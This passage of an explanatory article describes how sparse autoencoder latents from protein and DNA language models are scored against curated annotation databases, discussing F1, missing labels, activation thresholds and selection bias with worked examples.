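# Scoring sparse dictionary latents against protein and genome annotation databases

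## Protein and DNA language models, sparse dictionaries and annotation databases

Protein and DNA language models are neural networks that learn the statistics of biological sequences. They are trained only on the sequences, without labels showing which part of a protein binds zinc or where a gene begins, yet their internal activity carries a good deal of this information. To find out what that activity encodes, researchers use a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split it into thousands of units called latents. They then score how well the positions where a latent is active match the positions that biologists have annotated in a public database.

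### What the models predict

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists call each place in the chain a residue. A protein language model treats the chain as text, with one letter per residue. Researchers at Meta trained the ESM-2 family of models by hiding residues at random and having the model predict the missing amino acids from the remaining residues on both sides. Training usually hides 15% of residues, according to *Integrating Protein Language Models with Multimodal Embeddings to Accelerate Function Prediction*. To predict well, the model must learn which amino acids occur together. For example, enzymes of one family tend to keep the same few residues at the site where the chemistry happens, so the model can infer a hidden one from the surrounding sequence. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024), which applies sparse autoencoders to ESM-2, cites evidence that protein language models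 mostly store such patterns, preserved by evolution, rather than the physics of folding.

Evo 2 is a DNA language model that predicts each nucleotide in a sequence from the ones before it. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) describes a version with 7 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion nucleotides and one with 40 billion parameters trained on 9.3 trillion. The sequences came from bacteria, archaea, eukaryotes and the viruses that infect bacteria, and the model can process up to a million nucleotides at once. Changing a single nucleotide in a gene's start codon (a codon is a group of three nucleotides that specifies one amino acid) strongly shifted the probability that Evo 2 assigned to the sequence. After the start codon, the effect of a change varied with the nucleotide's position within its codon, repeating every three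 nucleotides. Evo 2 learned these patterns without being trained on gene annotations.

ESM-2 and Evo 2 both process a sequence in layers. At each layer, every residue or nucleotide has its own vector, a list of numbers that represents that position, and the layer updates the vector with information from other positions. Two arginines in the same protein will have different vectors because their surroundings differ. The smallest ESM-2 model has six layers and uses 320 numbers per residue at each layer, so it produces 572,160 numbers for a protein of 298 residues. In ESM-2 a residue's vector can reflect the whole chain, while in Evo 2 a nucleotide's vector reflects only the sequence up to that point, so the vector at the first base of a gene is computed without the rest of the gene.

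### From neurons to latents

Each of the 320 values is the output of one neuron. A single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated patterns rather than to just one, such as zinc-binding regions or segments that cross a membrane. The usual explanation is superposition. The model has more patterns to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each pattern as a direction in the 320-dimensional space, which is a particular mix of many neurons. Only 320 directions in this space can be at right angles to one another, but many more can be nearly at right angles, and they seldom interfere as long as few patterns occur at any one residue. Every neuron therefore contributes to many directions, which makes its value alone hard to interpret.

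A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover those directions. It rewrites the vector x as a sum:

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here b is an offset that is the same for every input. Each d_i is a direction with as many numbers as x, and together the directions make up the dictionary. The activation of latent i, f_i(x), is zero or positive and sets how much of d_i goes into the sum. The network's encoder computes the activations, typically by taking a weighted sum of the values in x for each latent and replacing negative results with zero. The decoder then adds up the directions in these amounts. After training, the directions stay fixed but the activations vary from residue to residue, and researchers compare these activations with annotations. Simon and Zou used 10,240 latents for each layer of the smallest ESM-2 model, or 32 per neuron.

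With that many directions, the same vector can be written in countless ways, and most of them would be as hard to interpret as the neurons. Training therefore has to favour sums in which only a few latents are active. One common method is the L1 penalty, which adds the sum of all activations, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the reconstruction error that training minimises. Simon and Zou used this method and tried weights between 0.07 and 0.2. Because the penalty grows with activation size, it also shrinks the activations of latents that should be strongly active. The other method keeps the k largest activations at each position and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active latents directly and needs no penalty on activation size, but it gives a simple position as many latents as a complicated one.

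Researchers can check the reconstruction by replacing the model's original vectors with the rebuilt ones and measuring how well it still predicts. Simon and Zou used a scale on which 100% is the performance of the untouched model and 0% is its performance with the vectors replaced by zeros. Their six autoencoders, one per layer, scored between 98.4% and 100%, so the latents together preserve nearly everything the predictions depend on. This score doesn't measure what any single latent responds to, and people who judge that by looking at examples may well disagree. Adams, Bai and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, and in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025) they reported a mixture of generic latents and latents specific to one protein family. Sorting thousands of latents requires a large set of sequences already annotated with their features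 and where each one occurs.

(Many papers call latents "features". In protein databases a feature is an annotation on the sequence, so "latent" avoids a confusion.)

### What the databases record

Biologists were keeping such records long before language models existed. The example here is XerC, an enzyme that cuts and rejoins DNA in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Together with its partner XerD, it separates bacterial chromosomes that have become joined, so that each daughter cell receives one. The table draws on UniProt's *P0A8P6 · XERC_ECOLI*, EcoliWiki's *xerC* and NCBI's *xerC site-specific tyrosine recombinase [ Escherichia coli str. K-12 substr. MG1655 ]*.

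| Resource | Annotation of XerC | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Prot | Core-binding domain | residues 2–88 |
| Swiss-Prot | Tyr recombinase domain | residues 109–288 |
| Swiss-Prot | Active site | residues 148, 172, 240, 243, 266 and 275 |
| InterPro | IPR002104, integrase catalytic domain | the stretch that matches the signature |
| Gene Ontology | "DNA binding", "chromosome segregation", "cytoplasm" and others | the whole protein |
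| RefSeq | gene *xerC* | bases 3,996,287–3,997,183 of the chromosome |

Swiss-Prot is the part of UniProt, the main public catalogue of proteins, that human curators review. Software annotates the much larger remainder, TrEMBL. Swiss-Prot held 573,661 entries in June 2025, according to *The PROSITE database for protein families, domains, and sites*. Each entry contains the protein's sequence, a free-text account of what the protein does, and a list of annotations, each with a type, a position or range, and often a description. For XerC, the list includes two domains (parts of a protein that fold as a unit and recur in many other proteins) and the six active-site residues that carry out the reaction. Residue 275, a tyrosine, forms a temporary bond with the DNA, and the entry records that replacing it with phenylalanine stops XerC from cutting DNA.

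Some Swiss-Prot annotations are not based on experiments on the protein itself. *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration* describes the entries as a mix of experimentally verified and computationally predicted information. A curator has evaluated this information, and the entry indicates its origin.

 

Annotation rules copy annotations from one protein to another. HAMAP's *MF 01808*, a rule for XerC proteins in other bacteria, uses the *E. coli* entry as its template. If a related protein has an arginine at the position corresponding to residue 148, the rule adds an active-site annotation there, and it treats the other sites in the same way. A few experiments on one protein can therefore lead to annotations in a great many entries.

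InterPro classifies proteins by signatures, which are computational descriptions of sequence patterns, built from known members of a family or known copies of a domain. Software can check any new sequence against them. InterPro takes its signatures from 13 member databases and merges those that describe the same thing into one entry, with a name, an identifier, a type and any associated Gene Ontology terms. An entry's type may be a family, a domain, a repeat, a site or a homologous superfamily (a group of proteins with a common origin). One protein usually matches several entries at different levels of detail. For a copy of XerD from another *E. coli* strain, EMBL-EBI, the institute that hosts InterPro, lists nine InterPro entries and 14 signatures from eight member databases.

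Swiss-Prot and InterPro both draw on PROSITE, which is one of InterPro's source databases and supplies 1,421 rules for annotating Swiss-Prot entries, so a latent's matches to the two are not independent evidence. InterPro signatures are sequence patterns, so a latent may match an entry simply because it responds to the same pattern, regardless of what the protein does in the cell.

The Gene Ontology (GO) is a controlled vocabulary with three branches: what a protein does at the molecular level, which biological process it takes part in, and where in the cell it is found. UniProt lists eleven GO terms for XerC. GO terms form a graph in which each term points to one or more broader terms. A protein with the term "tyrosine-based site-specific recombinase activity" therefore also has "site-specific recombinase activity", and XerC's entry shows both. GO terms apply to the whole protein, so "DNA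 binding" does not indicate which of XerC's 298 residues touch the DNA.

Each GO annotation has a code for its type of evidence. NCBI lists "DNA binding" for XerC three times, once from a direct assay, once by inference from an evolutionary ancestor and once from electronic annotation. In EcoliWiki, an electronic annotation of the same term is based on the protein's match with IPR002104, so this functional annotation comes from a domain signature.

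The counterpart for DNA is genome annotation. RefSeq, the reference collection of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), gives the start, end and type of the elements on a chromosome, and genome browsers draw them as tracks alongside the sequence. The *xerC* gene occupies 897 bases, or 298 codons plus a stop codon. In eukaryotes such as humans, the annotation also divides many genes into exons, which remain in the finished RNA, and introns, which the cell cuts out. Coordinates are valid for only one version of a genome. In the previous version of this *E. coli* chromosome, *xerC* starts at base 3,994,310, almost 2,000 bases earlier.

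### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers compare a latent with an annotation category, called a concept, by marking the latent as active or inactive and the concept as present or absent at each position. The concept's value at a position is called its label.

Take the Tyr recombinase domain of XerC, which is 180 residues long, and an invented latent that is active on 60 of the protein's 298 residues. Suppose that 45 of those 60 lie inside the domain. These are the true positives, where the latent is active and the label is present. The 15 active residues outside the domain are false positives. The 135 residues of the domain on which the latent is inactive are false negatives. Three measures follow:

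- Precision is the share of active positions that carry the label: 45 / (45 + 15) = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of labelled positions on which the latent is active: 45 / (45 + 135) = 0.25.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / (0.75 + 0.25) = 0.375.

The ordinary average of 0.75 and 0.25 is 0.5. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower value, so a latent needs both high precision and high recall to have a high F1.

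None of the three measures uses the true negatives, the 103 residues where the latent is inactive and the label absent, so the choice of proteins matters a great deal. A latent active on every residue of XerC would have a recall of 1, a precision of 180/298, or 0.60, and an F1 of 0.75, twice that of the more selective latent. If 999 proteins of the same length that lack the domain are added, the always-active latent's precision drops to 0.0006 and its F1 to almost 0, while the selective latent keeps its F1 of 0.375 if it stays inactive on all of them. Researchers therefore need to compute the score over a large and varied set of proteins or genomes for it to help them judge whether a latent responds where curators recorded a property.

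## Turning database entries into labels

Calculating precision and recall requires a yes-or-no label for every residue, but a Swiss-Prot entry only lists annotations. Researchers have to choose which annotations to use, decide when two of them belong to the same concept, and assign labels to residues without annotations. These choices are made before any latent is scored, and they affect the scores. This section follows Simon and Zou's pipeline for ESM-2 closely because later studies have borrowed parts of it.

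### From an entry to zeros and ones

Simon and Zou drew 50,000 proteins at random from Swiss-Prot, about 9% of the database. They considered only proteins shorter than 1,024 residues, so very long proteins contribute no labels, even if they contain many domains. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026) uses the same small ESM-2 model and gives 1,024 residues as the longest sequence it accepts.

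For each concept, a protein gets a row of zeros and ones as long as its sequence. XerC's Tyr recombinase domain covers residues 109 to 288 of 298, so the row for that concept has 108 zeros, 180 ones and 10 zeros. The concept "O-(3'-phospho-DNA)-tyrosine intermediate" applies only to residue 275, the tyrosine that bonds temporarily with DNA, so its row has a single one and 297 zeros.

Residue numbers start at 1 at the beginning of the chain. According to UniProt's *User Manual* (2025), the stored sequence is the precursor form of the protein, before the cell trims or modifies it. The sequence therefore includes any signal peptide, a short opening segment that directs the protein to its destination. Signal peptides can have labels even though the cell usually cuts them off.

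The pipeline also records which residues belong to the same annotated region, so that two copies of a domain in one protein remain two instances. Domain-adjusted recall depends on this because it counts regions found rather than residues found. Simon and Zou split the proteins into validation and test sets of 25,000 each.

Swiss-Prot contains the same protein from many related bacteria, and rules such as HAMAP's give all of them the same annotations, so a dozen randomly sampled instances of a concept may be close to a dozen copies of one sequence. When Setlur and colleagues chose 50,000 proteins for their own analysis, they avoided this by grouping all Swiss-Prot sequences that were at least 30% identical over most of their length, then taking at most one protein from each group.

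### Which annotations become concepts

Simon and Zou scored latents against 17 of the many fields in a Swiss-Prot entry. They used the remaining fields only as input to a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote descriptions of latents.

| Kind of annotation | Scored | Left out of the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Sites and bonds | active sites, binding sites, disulfide bonds | non-standard residues |
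| Structure | helices, strands, turns, coiled coils | transmembrane and intramembrane segments |
| Chemical additions | sugars, lipids, other modified residues | cofactors |
| Targeting | signal peptides, transit peptides | |
| Parts of the chain | domains, motifs, zinc fingers, regions of interest, stretches of unusual composition | repeats, DNA-binding regions, general comments on domains |
| Function | | EC numbers, catalytic activity, regulation, function text, protein family, Gene Ontology functions |

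The whole bottom row is missing from the scoring for an obvious reason. Like a Gene Ontology term, an EC number, which classifies the reaction an enzyme carries out, has no position to compare with a latent's activations. (Researchers can still compare them protein by protein.)

Transmembrane segments, repeats and DNA-binding regions have start and end positions, as domains do. Without them, a latent for membrane-spanning segments in general has no matching concept. The nearest candidate is a domain such as "ABC transmembrane type-1", for which the latent would have low precision because it would also be active in all the other membrane proteins. Its low score would reflect the choice of fields and would not mean that the latent is hard to interpret.

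A concept with two or three examples can't give a meaningful score, so Simon and Zou kept a concept only if the validation half contained more than 10 separate regions of it or more than 1,500 labelled residues. This left 433 concepts. The threshold is low enough that 11 active-site residues qualify, although 25,000 proteins of XerC's length would contain about 7.5 million residues. Eight copies of a 200-residue domain also qualify, because they total 1,600 residues. For a concept with 11 regions, finding one more or one fewer changes the recall by 0.09.

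Most of the 433 concepts seem to be fairly rare. When Simon and Zou compared training settings for their autoencoders, they applied the same filter to a fifth of the validation proteins, and only 135 concepts passed. The other 298 had at most 10 regions in roughly 5,000 proteins, which suggests about 50 or fewer in the full validation half.

### How names divide the concepts

Within a field, the concept an annotation belongs to depends on its name, which follows curators' conventions. For example, CBS domains are small and usually occur in pairs. Swiss-Prot numbers the copies along the chain, so Simon and Zou list "CBS 1" and "CBS 2" as separate concepts. The same happens with fibronectin type-III domains, LIM zinc-binding domains and several others.

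Suppose a latent is active on every residue of every CBS domain and nowhere else, and that each protein has two copies of equal length. Measured against "CBS 1", the latent has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.5, because half of its active residues are in the second copy. Its F1 is 0.67 against "CBS 1" and the same against "CBS 2". With n equal copies per protein, the F1 is 2/(n + 1), or 0.5 for three copies and 0.4 for four. Numbering the copies separately therefore lowers the score of a latent that a biologist would call a perfect domain detector by a third or more. The latent may also count as a match for two concepts where the biologist would see one.

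Other names overlap on purpose. Zinc fingers have the specific concepts "CR-type", "PHD-type" and "RING-type", and also a concept called "any", which covers every type. Signal peptides have "Tat-type signal" and "any", and transit peptides, which direct proteins to compartments inside the cell, have "Mitochondrion" and "any". A residue in a RING finger therefore carries both the "RING-type" and "any" labels. A latent specific to RING fingers can score very well on "RING-type" but poorly on "any", because it misses most of the instances of "any".

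Some names are hard to use outside the protein family they come from. The regions of interest include concepts called "A", "NMP" and "Domain II". "N-acetyltransferase" appears twice, once as a domain and once as a region. The "Nudix box", a short motif, and "Nudix hydrolase", the domain that contains it, are separate concepts. So 433 is a count of database names, and merging the numbered copies or dropping the "any" categories would change both that count and the number of concepts that latents match.

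### Curated positions and automatic spans

InterPro is another source of labels. Setlur and colleagues labeled a residue with an InterPro entry if the residue lay inside a stretch associated with that entry. For each latent, they considered any entry found in at least three of the proteins sampled for it. The stretches are matches to InterPro's signatures and tend to be much longer than the sites curators mark. In XerC, a latent active only on the catalytic tyrosine fits the curated position exactly but covers a tiny part of InterPro's catalytic-domain span.

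Software assigns spans, so they are more consistent than annotations that depend on a curator having reviewed the protein. A signature that matches a domain in one protein will usually match it in a close relative too.

Curated and automatic annotations are not fully separate, though. The sample entry in UniProt's manual is human granzyme A, an enzyme that cuts other proteins. It is a reviewed Swiss-Prot entry, but its evidence for membership in the peptidase S1 family is a PROSITE rule. UniProt also copies information in the other direction, from well-studied Swiss-Prot entries to TrEMBL proteins in the same InterPro group.

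### Missing annotations count as negatives

A zero in a label row can mean either that the residue lacks the property or that nobody has looked, and the scoring treats both the same way. This is the main weakness of database labels, and for some kinds of annotation the gaps are large. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* gives the example of the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database, which had only about 350 curated motifs as of 2025. Identifying a motif experimentally is slow and laborious because researchers must first find protein regions that share a function and then align them.

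The effect of missing labels on a score can be calculated for a concept with N true residues, a fraction m of which have no label, and a perfect latent that is active on all N residues and nowhere else.

- The latent is active on (1 − m)N labelled residues, which count as true positives.
- The mN unlabelled residues count as false positives, although the latent is right about them.
- There are no false negatives, so recall is 1.

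Precision is therefore 1 − m, and

F1 = 2(1 − m) / (2 − m)

Suppose a fraction m of the residues that truly have a concept are unlabelled in the database. A latent that activates on exactly the true residues then has a precision of 1 − m and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2(1 − m)/(2 − m). Simon and Zou count a latent as matching a concept when its F1 is above 0.5, so this latent fails to match when m is greater than 2/3.

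| Share of true residues without a label | Precision of a perfect latent | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

If a latent's true precision and recall are equal and the missing labels are spread evenly, its measured F1 is its true F1 multiplied by 2(1 − m)/(2 − m), where m is the fraction of labels that are missing. For example, a latent with a true F1 of 0.75 scores 0.5 when half of the labels are missing.

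Gaps in the labels can also change which latent scores best. Curators often annotate one family thoroughly and leave a related one for later. If they have labelled a motif in the first family but not the second, and both families have the same number of instances, a latent active on the motif in both families has an F1 of 0.67. A latent active on it only in the first family has an F1 of 1, so it ranks higher even though it has learned a narrower pattern. Testing on held-out proteins from the same database doesn't reveal the problem, because the same labels are missing there.

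Simon and Zou looked at some of these apparent errors individually. One latent is active on a single conserved residue in the Nudix box, a motif found in Nudix hydrolase enzymes. Every protein that strongly activated the latent had a Nudix box annotation in Swiss-Prot except B2GFH1. The sequence around the active residue in B2GFH1 closely resembles the annotated motifs, and InterPro lists a Nudix motif for the protein. Another latent is active over about 80 residues of peptidase S1 domains. It was also active in a protein with no such domain in Swiss-Prot, though InterPro lists one.

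Both look like real gaps in Swiss-Prot, but InterPro confirms only that the motif or domain is somewhere in the protein, and a signature match is weaker support than an experiment would be. A third case is more speculative. One latent is active in bacterial glycosyltransferases, enzymes that transfer sugars. In one of these proteins, it is active next to the annotated binding sites for a sugar nucleotide and for magnesium. Most of the other proteins that activate it have only a text description of their function, so Simon and Zou used the annotated protein to propose binding sites in the others. They note that these proposals still need validation.

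### How large the gap can be

Three hand-picked examples do not show how often false positives are due to missing labels. This can be measured for helices and strands. Swiss-Prot annotates them only in regions that experiments have characterised, but software can label them throughout a protein from its three-dimensional structure.

In *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1*, Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) made this comparison using Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. They scored probes, classifiers trained on labelled examples to read a property from the model's activation vectors. A probe can draw on all the values in a vector, so the results describe what the activations contain rather than how individual latents score. They computed F1 as Simon and Zou did, with precision counted per residue and recall per region.

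One set of labels came from Swiss-Prot and covered 99 proteins. A second, dense set covered 393 proteins and came from running DSSP, a program that assigns helix, strand or coil to each residue, on structures predicted by AlphaFold. At the best layer for each set of labels, F1 against the dense labels was 0.85 for helices and 0.83 for strands, compared with 0.41 and 0.33 against Swiss-Prot.

Jedryszek and colleagues then checked the false positives against AlphaFold structures. Of the residues that counted as helix errors against Swiss-Prot, 90% were helices in those structures (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%), compared with 36% of unannotated residues, so the probe was detecting actual helices. The result for strands was weaker. Only 61% of the apparent errors were strands, compared with 10% of unannotated residues, so a substantial share of the strand errors may be real mistakes by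 the probe.

AlphaFold's structures are predictions, and they could differ from Boltz-1's. When the team took the dense labels from Boltz-1's own structures, the helix score changed by 0.06 to 0.08, far less than the gap of 0.44. This test rules out disagreement between the two models as the main cause of the gap, although it can't detect mistakes that both models make.

The size of the drop fits the formula reasonably well. If the probe's precision and recall were both 0.85 with complete labels, its F1 would fall to 0.41 when about 68% of the helix residues had no label. This estimate is rough because the two sets of labels covered different numbers of proteins and the study counted recall by region.

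Missing labels may also help explain why helices, strands and turns are all absent from Simon and Zou's list of matched concepts for ESM-2, even though they scored latents against all three. In Boltz-1, the best single latent reached an F1 of 0.73 for helices and 0.51 for strands against the dense labels. With 68% of the labels missing, a score of 0.73 would drop to about 0.35, and the latent would not count as a match. Alternatively, the smallest ESM-2 model may have no latent for helices in general. Swiss-Prot labels alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

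Jedryszek and colleagues conclude that scores against sparse annotations are lower bounds on what a model represents. This is reasonable for a probe or latent chosen in advance. It is less safe for the best of thousands of latents on a rare concept because, as they point out, choosing the highest-scoring latent can inflate the score.

### Labels computed from geometry

Structures can also provide labels for shapes that have no name in any database. Setlur and colleagues did this for ESM-2 latents using AlphaFold structures, with each residue represented by one backbone carbon atom. They described each residue's surroundings with 44 numbers computed from a window of 21 residues. Most of the numbers describe geometry, such as how strongly the chain bends or twists and how many other residues are close by. A few describe the rough amino-acid composition.

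For each latent, they then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the latent is active at a residue. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all cut-offs on the classifier's output. A perfect classifier scores 1, while guessing scores about 0.01 because latents were active on about 1% of a protein's residues.

The significance test shuffled the active residues within each protein 100 times, recomputed the score, and corrected for the number of latents tested. A similar test for InterPro labels used F1.

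| ESM-2 layer | Latents with a significant InterPro label | Latents with a significant geometric prediction | Share of geometrically annotated latents scoring above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.0% | 84.4% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 61.5% | 92.8% | 18.3% |
| 6 | 67.7% | 94.5% | 8.1% |

The difference between the last two columns matters because geometry predicts the activity of nearly all latents better than chance, which is a very low baseline here, but predicts most of them poorly. The high coverage is evidence that latents are related to local shape in some way, but shape explains much of where a latent is active for only a minority of them.

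For that minority, geometry can add detail that a database label lacks. In layer 4, four latents all matched the InterPro label "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", but they were active on different parts of the protein Q15120. One was active at both ends of a helix-rich region, another in its middle, a third on the segments connecting it to the next helix-rich region, and the fourth on that next region. All four had geometric scores above 0.65.

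Geometric labelling fits a separate classifier to each latent, so a high score shows only that some combination of the 44 numbers predicts the latent's activity. A person still has to name the pattern. Setlur and colleagues also acknowledge that explaining one model's latents with structures predicted by another model may be circular, and they checked a small subset against experimentally determined structures.

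The approach is most useful for proteins that databases have not annotated. Setlur and colleagues applied the trained classifiers to 50,000 protein families known only from DNA collected in the environment, which often have no InterPro labels. On these proteins, 420 of the 10,240 latents at layer 6 had a median score above 0.5. AlphaFold is less confident about these proteins' structures, so the labels for them are also less reliable.

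## Deciding when a latent counts as active

The label at a residue is yes or no, but a latent's activation is a number, which may be 0.02 at one residue and 7 at the next. To compare the two, researchers choose a threshold and call the latent active wherever its activation is higher. Changing only the threshold can change whether a latent matches a concept.

### Putting activations on one scale

A threshold of 0.5 means little unless all latents share a scale, and nothing in the reconstruction gives them one. The sum that rebuilds the model's vector contains only the products f_i(x) d_i. Multiplying the encoder weights and offset of latent i by 10 makes all its activations ten times larger, and dividing its direction d_i by 10 cancels the change:

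(10 f_i(x)) (d_i / 10) = f_i(x) d_i

Doubling a latent's direction and halving its activations leaves the reconstructed vector unchanged, but a threshold of 0.5 then marks different residues. Setlur and colleagues prevent this rescaling by holding every direction at length 1 during training. Even then, one latent's activations may peak at 2 and another's at 20, so the same threshold is a different fraction of each latent's peak.

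Simon and Zou divide each latent's activations by the highest value it reached on 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins. They do this by scaling the latent's encoder weights down and its decoder direction up by that value. Each latent then ranges from 0 to 1 on those proteins, so a threshold of 0.5 means half of its highest activation there. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same scaling after training so that they could compare dictionaries of different designs.

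This method is weak because it relies on a single value, the maximum. If a latent usually peaks at 4 but reaches 40 in one odd protein, its usual peaks are scaled to 0.1, and any threshold above 0.1 misses them. Scanning more proteins can only raise the maximum, so the thresholds also depend on the size of the scan.

A quantile cut-off is less fragile because one extreme value barely moves it. For their geometric labels, Setlur and colleagues collect a latent's non-zero activations in the sampled proteins and call the top fifth active. But this rule always counts a fifth of the non-zero activations as active, even when there is no natural break between strong and weak ones.

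Scaling also affects the comparison with the model's own neurons, which Simon and Zou scored as a baseline. Neuron activations can be negative, so Simon and Zou mapped each neuron's lowest value to 0 and its highest to 1. A threshold of 0 then marks almost every residue as active, and a neuron that represents a concept with strongly negative values can't match that concept at any threshold.

### The threshold sweep

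Some latents activate strongly on a concept and weakly on other things, while others activate only on the concept. No single threshold suits both, so Simon and Zou try thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 for each pair of latent and concept and keep the highest F1.

Consider a hypothetical latent scored against a concept with 100 labelled residues, with recall counted per residue. Its F1 is twice the number of hits (labelled residues where the latent is active), divided by the total number of active residues plus 100.

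| Threshold | Active residues | Labelled among them | Precision | Recall | F1 | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 95 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.475 | Covers the concept but is mostly active elsewhere |
| 0.15 | 160 | 90 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.69 | A loose detector |
| 0.5 | 80 | 72 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 | A good detector with some gaps |
| 0.6 | 60 | 57 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.71 | Reliable when active, but misses over two fifths |
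| 0.8 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | Specific to some subtype of the concept |

This latent scores 0.80 in the sweep, well above Simon and Zou's cut-off of 0.5 for a match. It would not have matched at an activation threshold of 0 or 0.8.

The reported score covers only the latent's stronger activations. The latent is active on 300 residues, but on 220 of them its activation is 0.5 or less, and only 23 of those 220 carry the label. The decoder still uses these weak activations to rebuild the vector, so switching the latent off in the model removes them too. This latent can fairly be described as detecting the concept when strongly active, but not as detecting the concept in general, because most of its activations are weak and few of the weak ones fall on labelled residues.

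The example also shows how an outlier can change the result. Suppose the scan had included one more protein, with a residue at 5⅓ times the old maximum. The 0.15 threshold would mark the residues that 0.8 marked before, and the three higher thresholds would mark only the outlier. Ignoring that one residue, the best F1 would be 0.475, at a threshold of 0. The latent would no longer match, even though its activity on the 100 labelled residues had not changed.

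Other groups use different thresholds. In *ProtSAE*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) match latents of a much larger ESM-2 model to Gene Ontology terms and search eight values, six of them at or below 0.25. For InterPro labels, Setlur and colleagues try 100 evenly spaced values from zero to the latent's maximum, which covers the gap between 0.15 and 0.5 in Simon and Zou's grid. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, fix the threshold at 0.6 of the maximum. On the invented latent, that rule gives an F1 of 0.71. Scores from these studies are therefore not directly comparable, even for concepts with the same name.

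### A threshold of zero when only k values survive

In a dictionary trained with the L1 penalty, a latent's activation is above zero whenever its own weighted sum of the vector at that residue is positive. In a dictionary that keeps only the k largest values, the latent's value must also be among those k. The same weighted sum can therefore be kept at a residue where few other latents have larger sums and set to zero at a residue where many do. With a threshold of zero, whether the latent counts as active then depends on its rank among the other latents.

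How much this matters depends on k and the dictionary size. At a threshold of zero, the average latent is active on a fraction of positions equal to the number of active latents per position divided by the total number of latents.

| Dictionary | Sparsity method | Active latents per position | Average share of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setlur and colleagues, layers 2, 4 and 6 | L1 penalty | 335, 252 and 727 of 10,240 | 3.3%, 2.5% and 7.1% |
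| Parsan, Yang and Yang | k largest | 100 of 20,480 | 0.5% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | k largest | 256 of 2,048 | 12.5% |

The average latent in Jedryszek and Crook's dictionary is active on 12.5% of residues, so with a threshold of zero its precision can't exceed 0.008 for a concept that covers one residue in a thousand. That threshold is therefore useless for rare concepts, and any useful precision depends on their cut at 0.6 of the maximum activation. For a latent active on 0.5% of positions, the highest possible precision for the same concept is 0.2, which is still low.

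A variant called BatchTopK sets the limit across a whole batch of positions, so some positions can have more active latents than others. Without modification, a latent's activity would depend on which other proteins are in the batch. The usual remedy is to replace the batch limit after training with one learned cut-off, as Yu and Olson (2026) describe in *VFUSE*, which trains such dictionaries on protein design models. A latent then counts as active at a threshold of zero only if it exceeds this cut-off, and weaker activations become zero. If the cut-off is 1 and a latent's maximum is 4, its non-zero activations are all at least 0.25 after scaling, so thresholds of 0 and 0.15 give identical scores.

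### Choosing the best of 22 million scores

Keeping the best threshold is one of several selections in Simon and Zou's procedure. They first trained 20 autoencoders per layer and kept the one whose best latents had the highest average F1 on a fifth of the validation proteins. They then scored its 10,240 latents against 433 concepts at five thresholds, which gives 22,169,600 scores per layer, or 51,200 for each concept.

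The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose 20 latents each have a true recall of 0.70 for a concept, the sample contains 11 regions of that concept, and the latents' misses are independent. The best of the 20 will find 10.2 regions on average, a recall of 0.93, but its recall on new proteins should be about 0.70. This bias shrinks as the number of examples grows, so it is largest for rare concepts.

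The 22 million scores are far from independent because neighbouring thresholds mark many of the same residues and related latents overlap, so a grid of 100 thresholds adds less than 20 times the bias of a grid of five. Chance alone also doesn't easily produce a match. Simon and Zou repeated the whole procedure on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights and found no latent that matched a Swiss-Prot concept, though hundreds matched single amino acids. The selection mostly exaggerates real associations rather than creating false ones.

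The direct fix is to re-measure the chosen pairs on held-out proteins, as Simon and Zou do with the test half of their sample. A random split only partly achieves this, because close relatives can fall in both halves. Yu and Olson measured the effect with classifiers that use all latents of a design model to separate toxins and other virulent proteins from harmless ones. They grouped proteins at 30% sequence identity and kept each group on one side of the split. Compared with a random split, the area under the ROC curve (explained below) fell from 0.88 to 0.82 at one layer and from 0.72 to 0.60 at another. These figures are noisy because they come from only 275 pairs of proteins, but one would expect a drop if the classifiers partly recognised families.

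Some studies reduce the problem before or after scoring instead:

- Hou, Liu and Shen, in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, drop any motif with fewer than 20 annotated residues, because one of their 40,960 latents might match it by chance. This leaves 270 motifs.
- Jedryszek and Crook subtract the F1 that shuffled labels give for the same concept. This matters for common concepts. A latent active at random on 40% of residues has an F1 of about 0.4 for a concept that covers 40% of them.
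- Setlur and colleagues add the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to their shuffling test. It limits the expected share of false discoveries among the latents declared significant to 5%.

A shuffling test has to repeat every step that could have fitted noise. In their main test, Setlur and colleagues shuffled the latent's active residues but did not retrain the geometric classifier for each shuffle. When they did retrain it for every shuffle at layer 4, the number of significant latents fell by only about 0.3%, so skipping the retraining made little difference at that layer.

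### Scores that need no threshold

Three common measures use the activations as they are.

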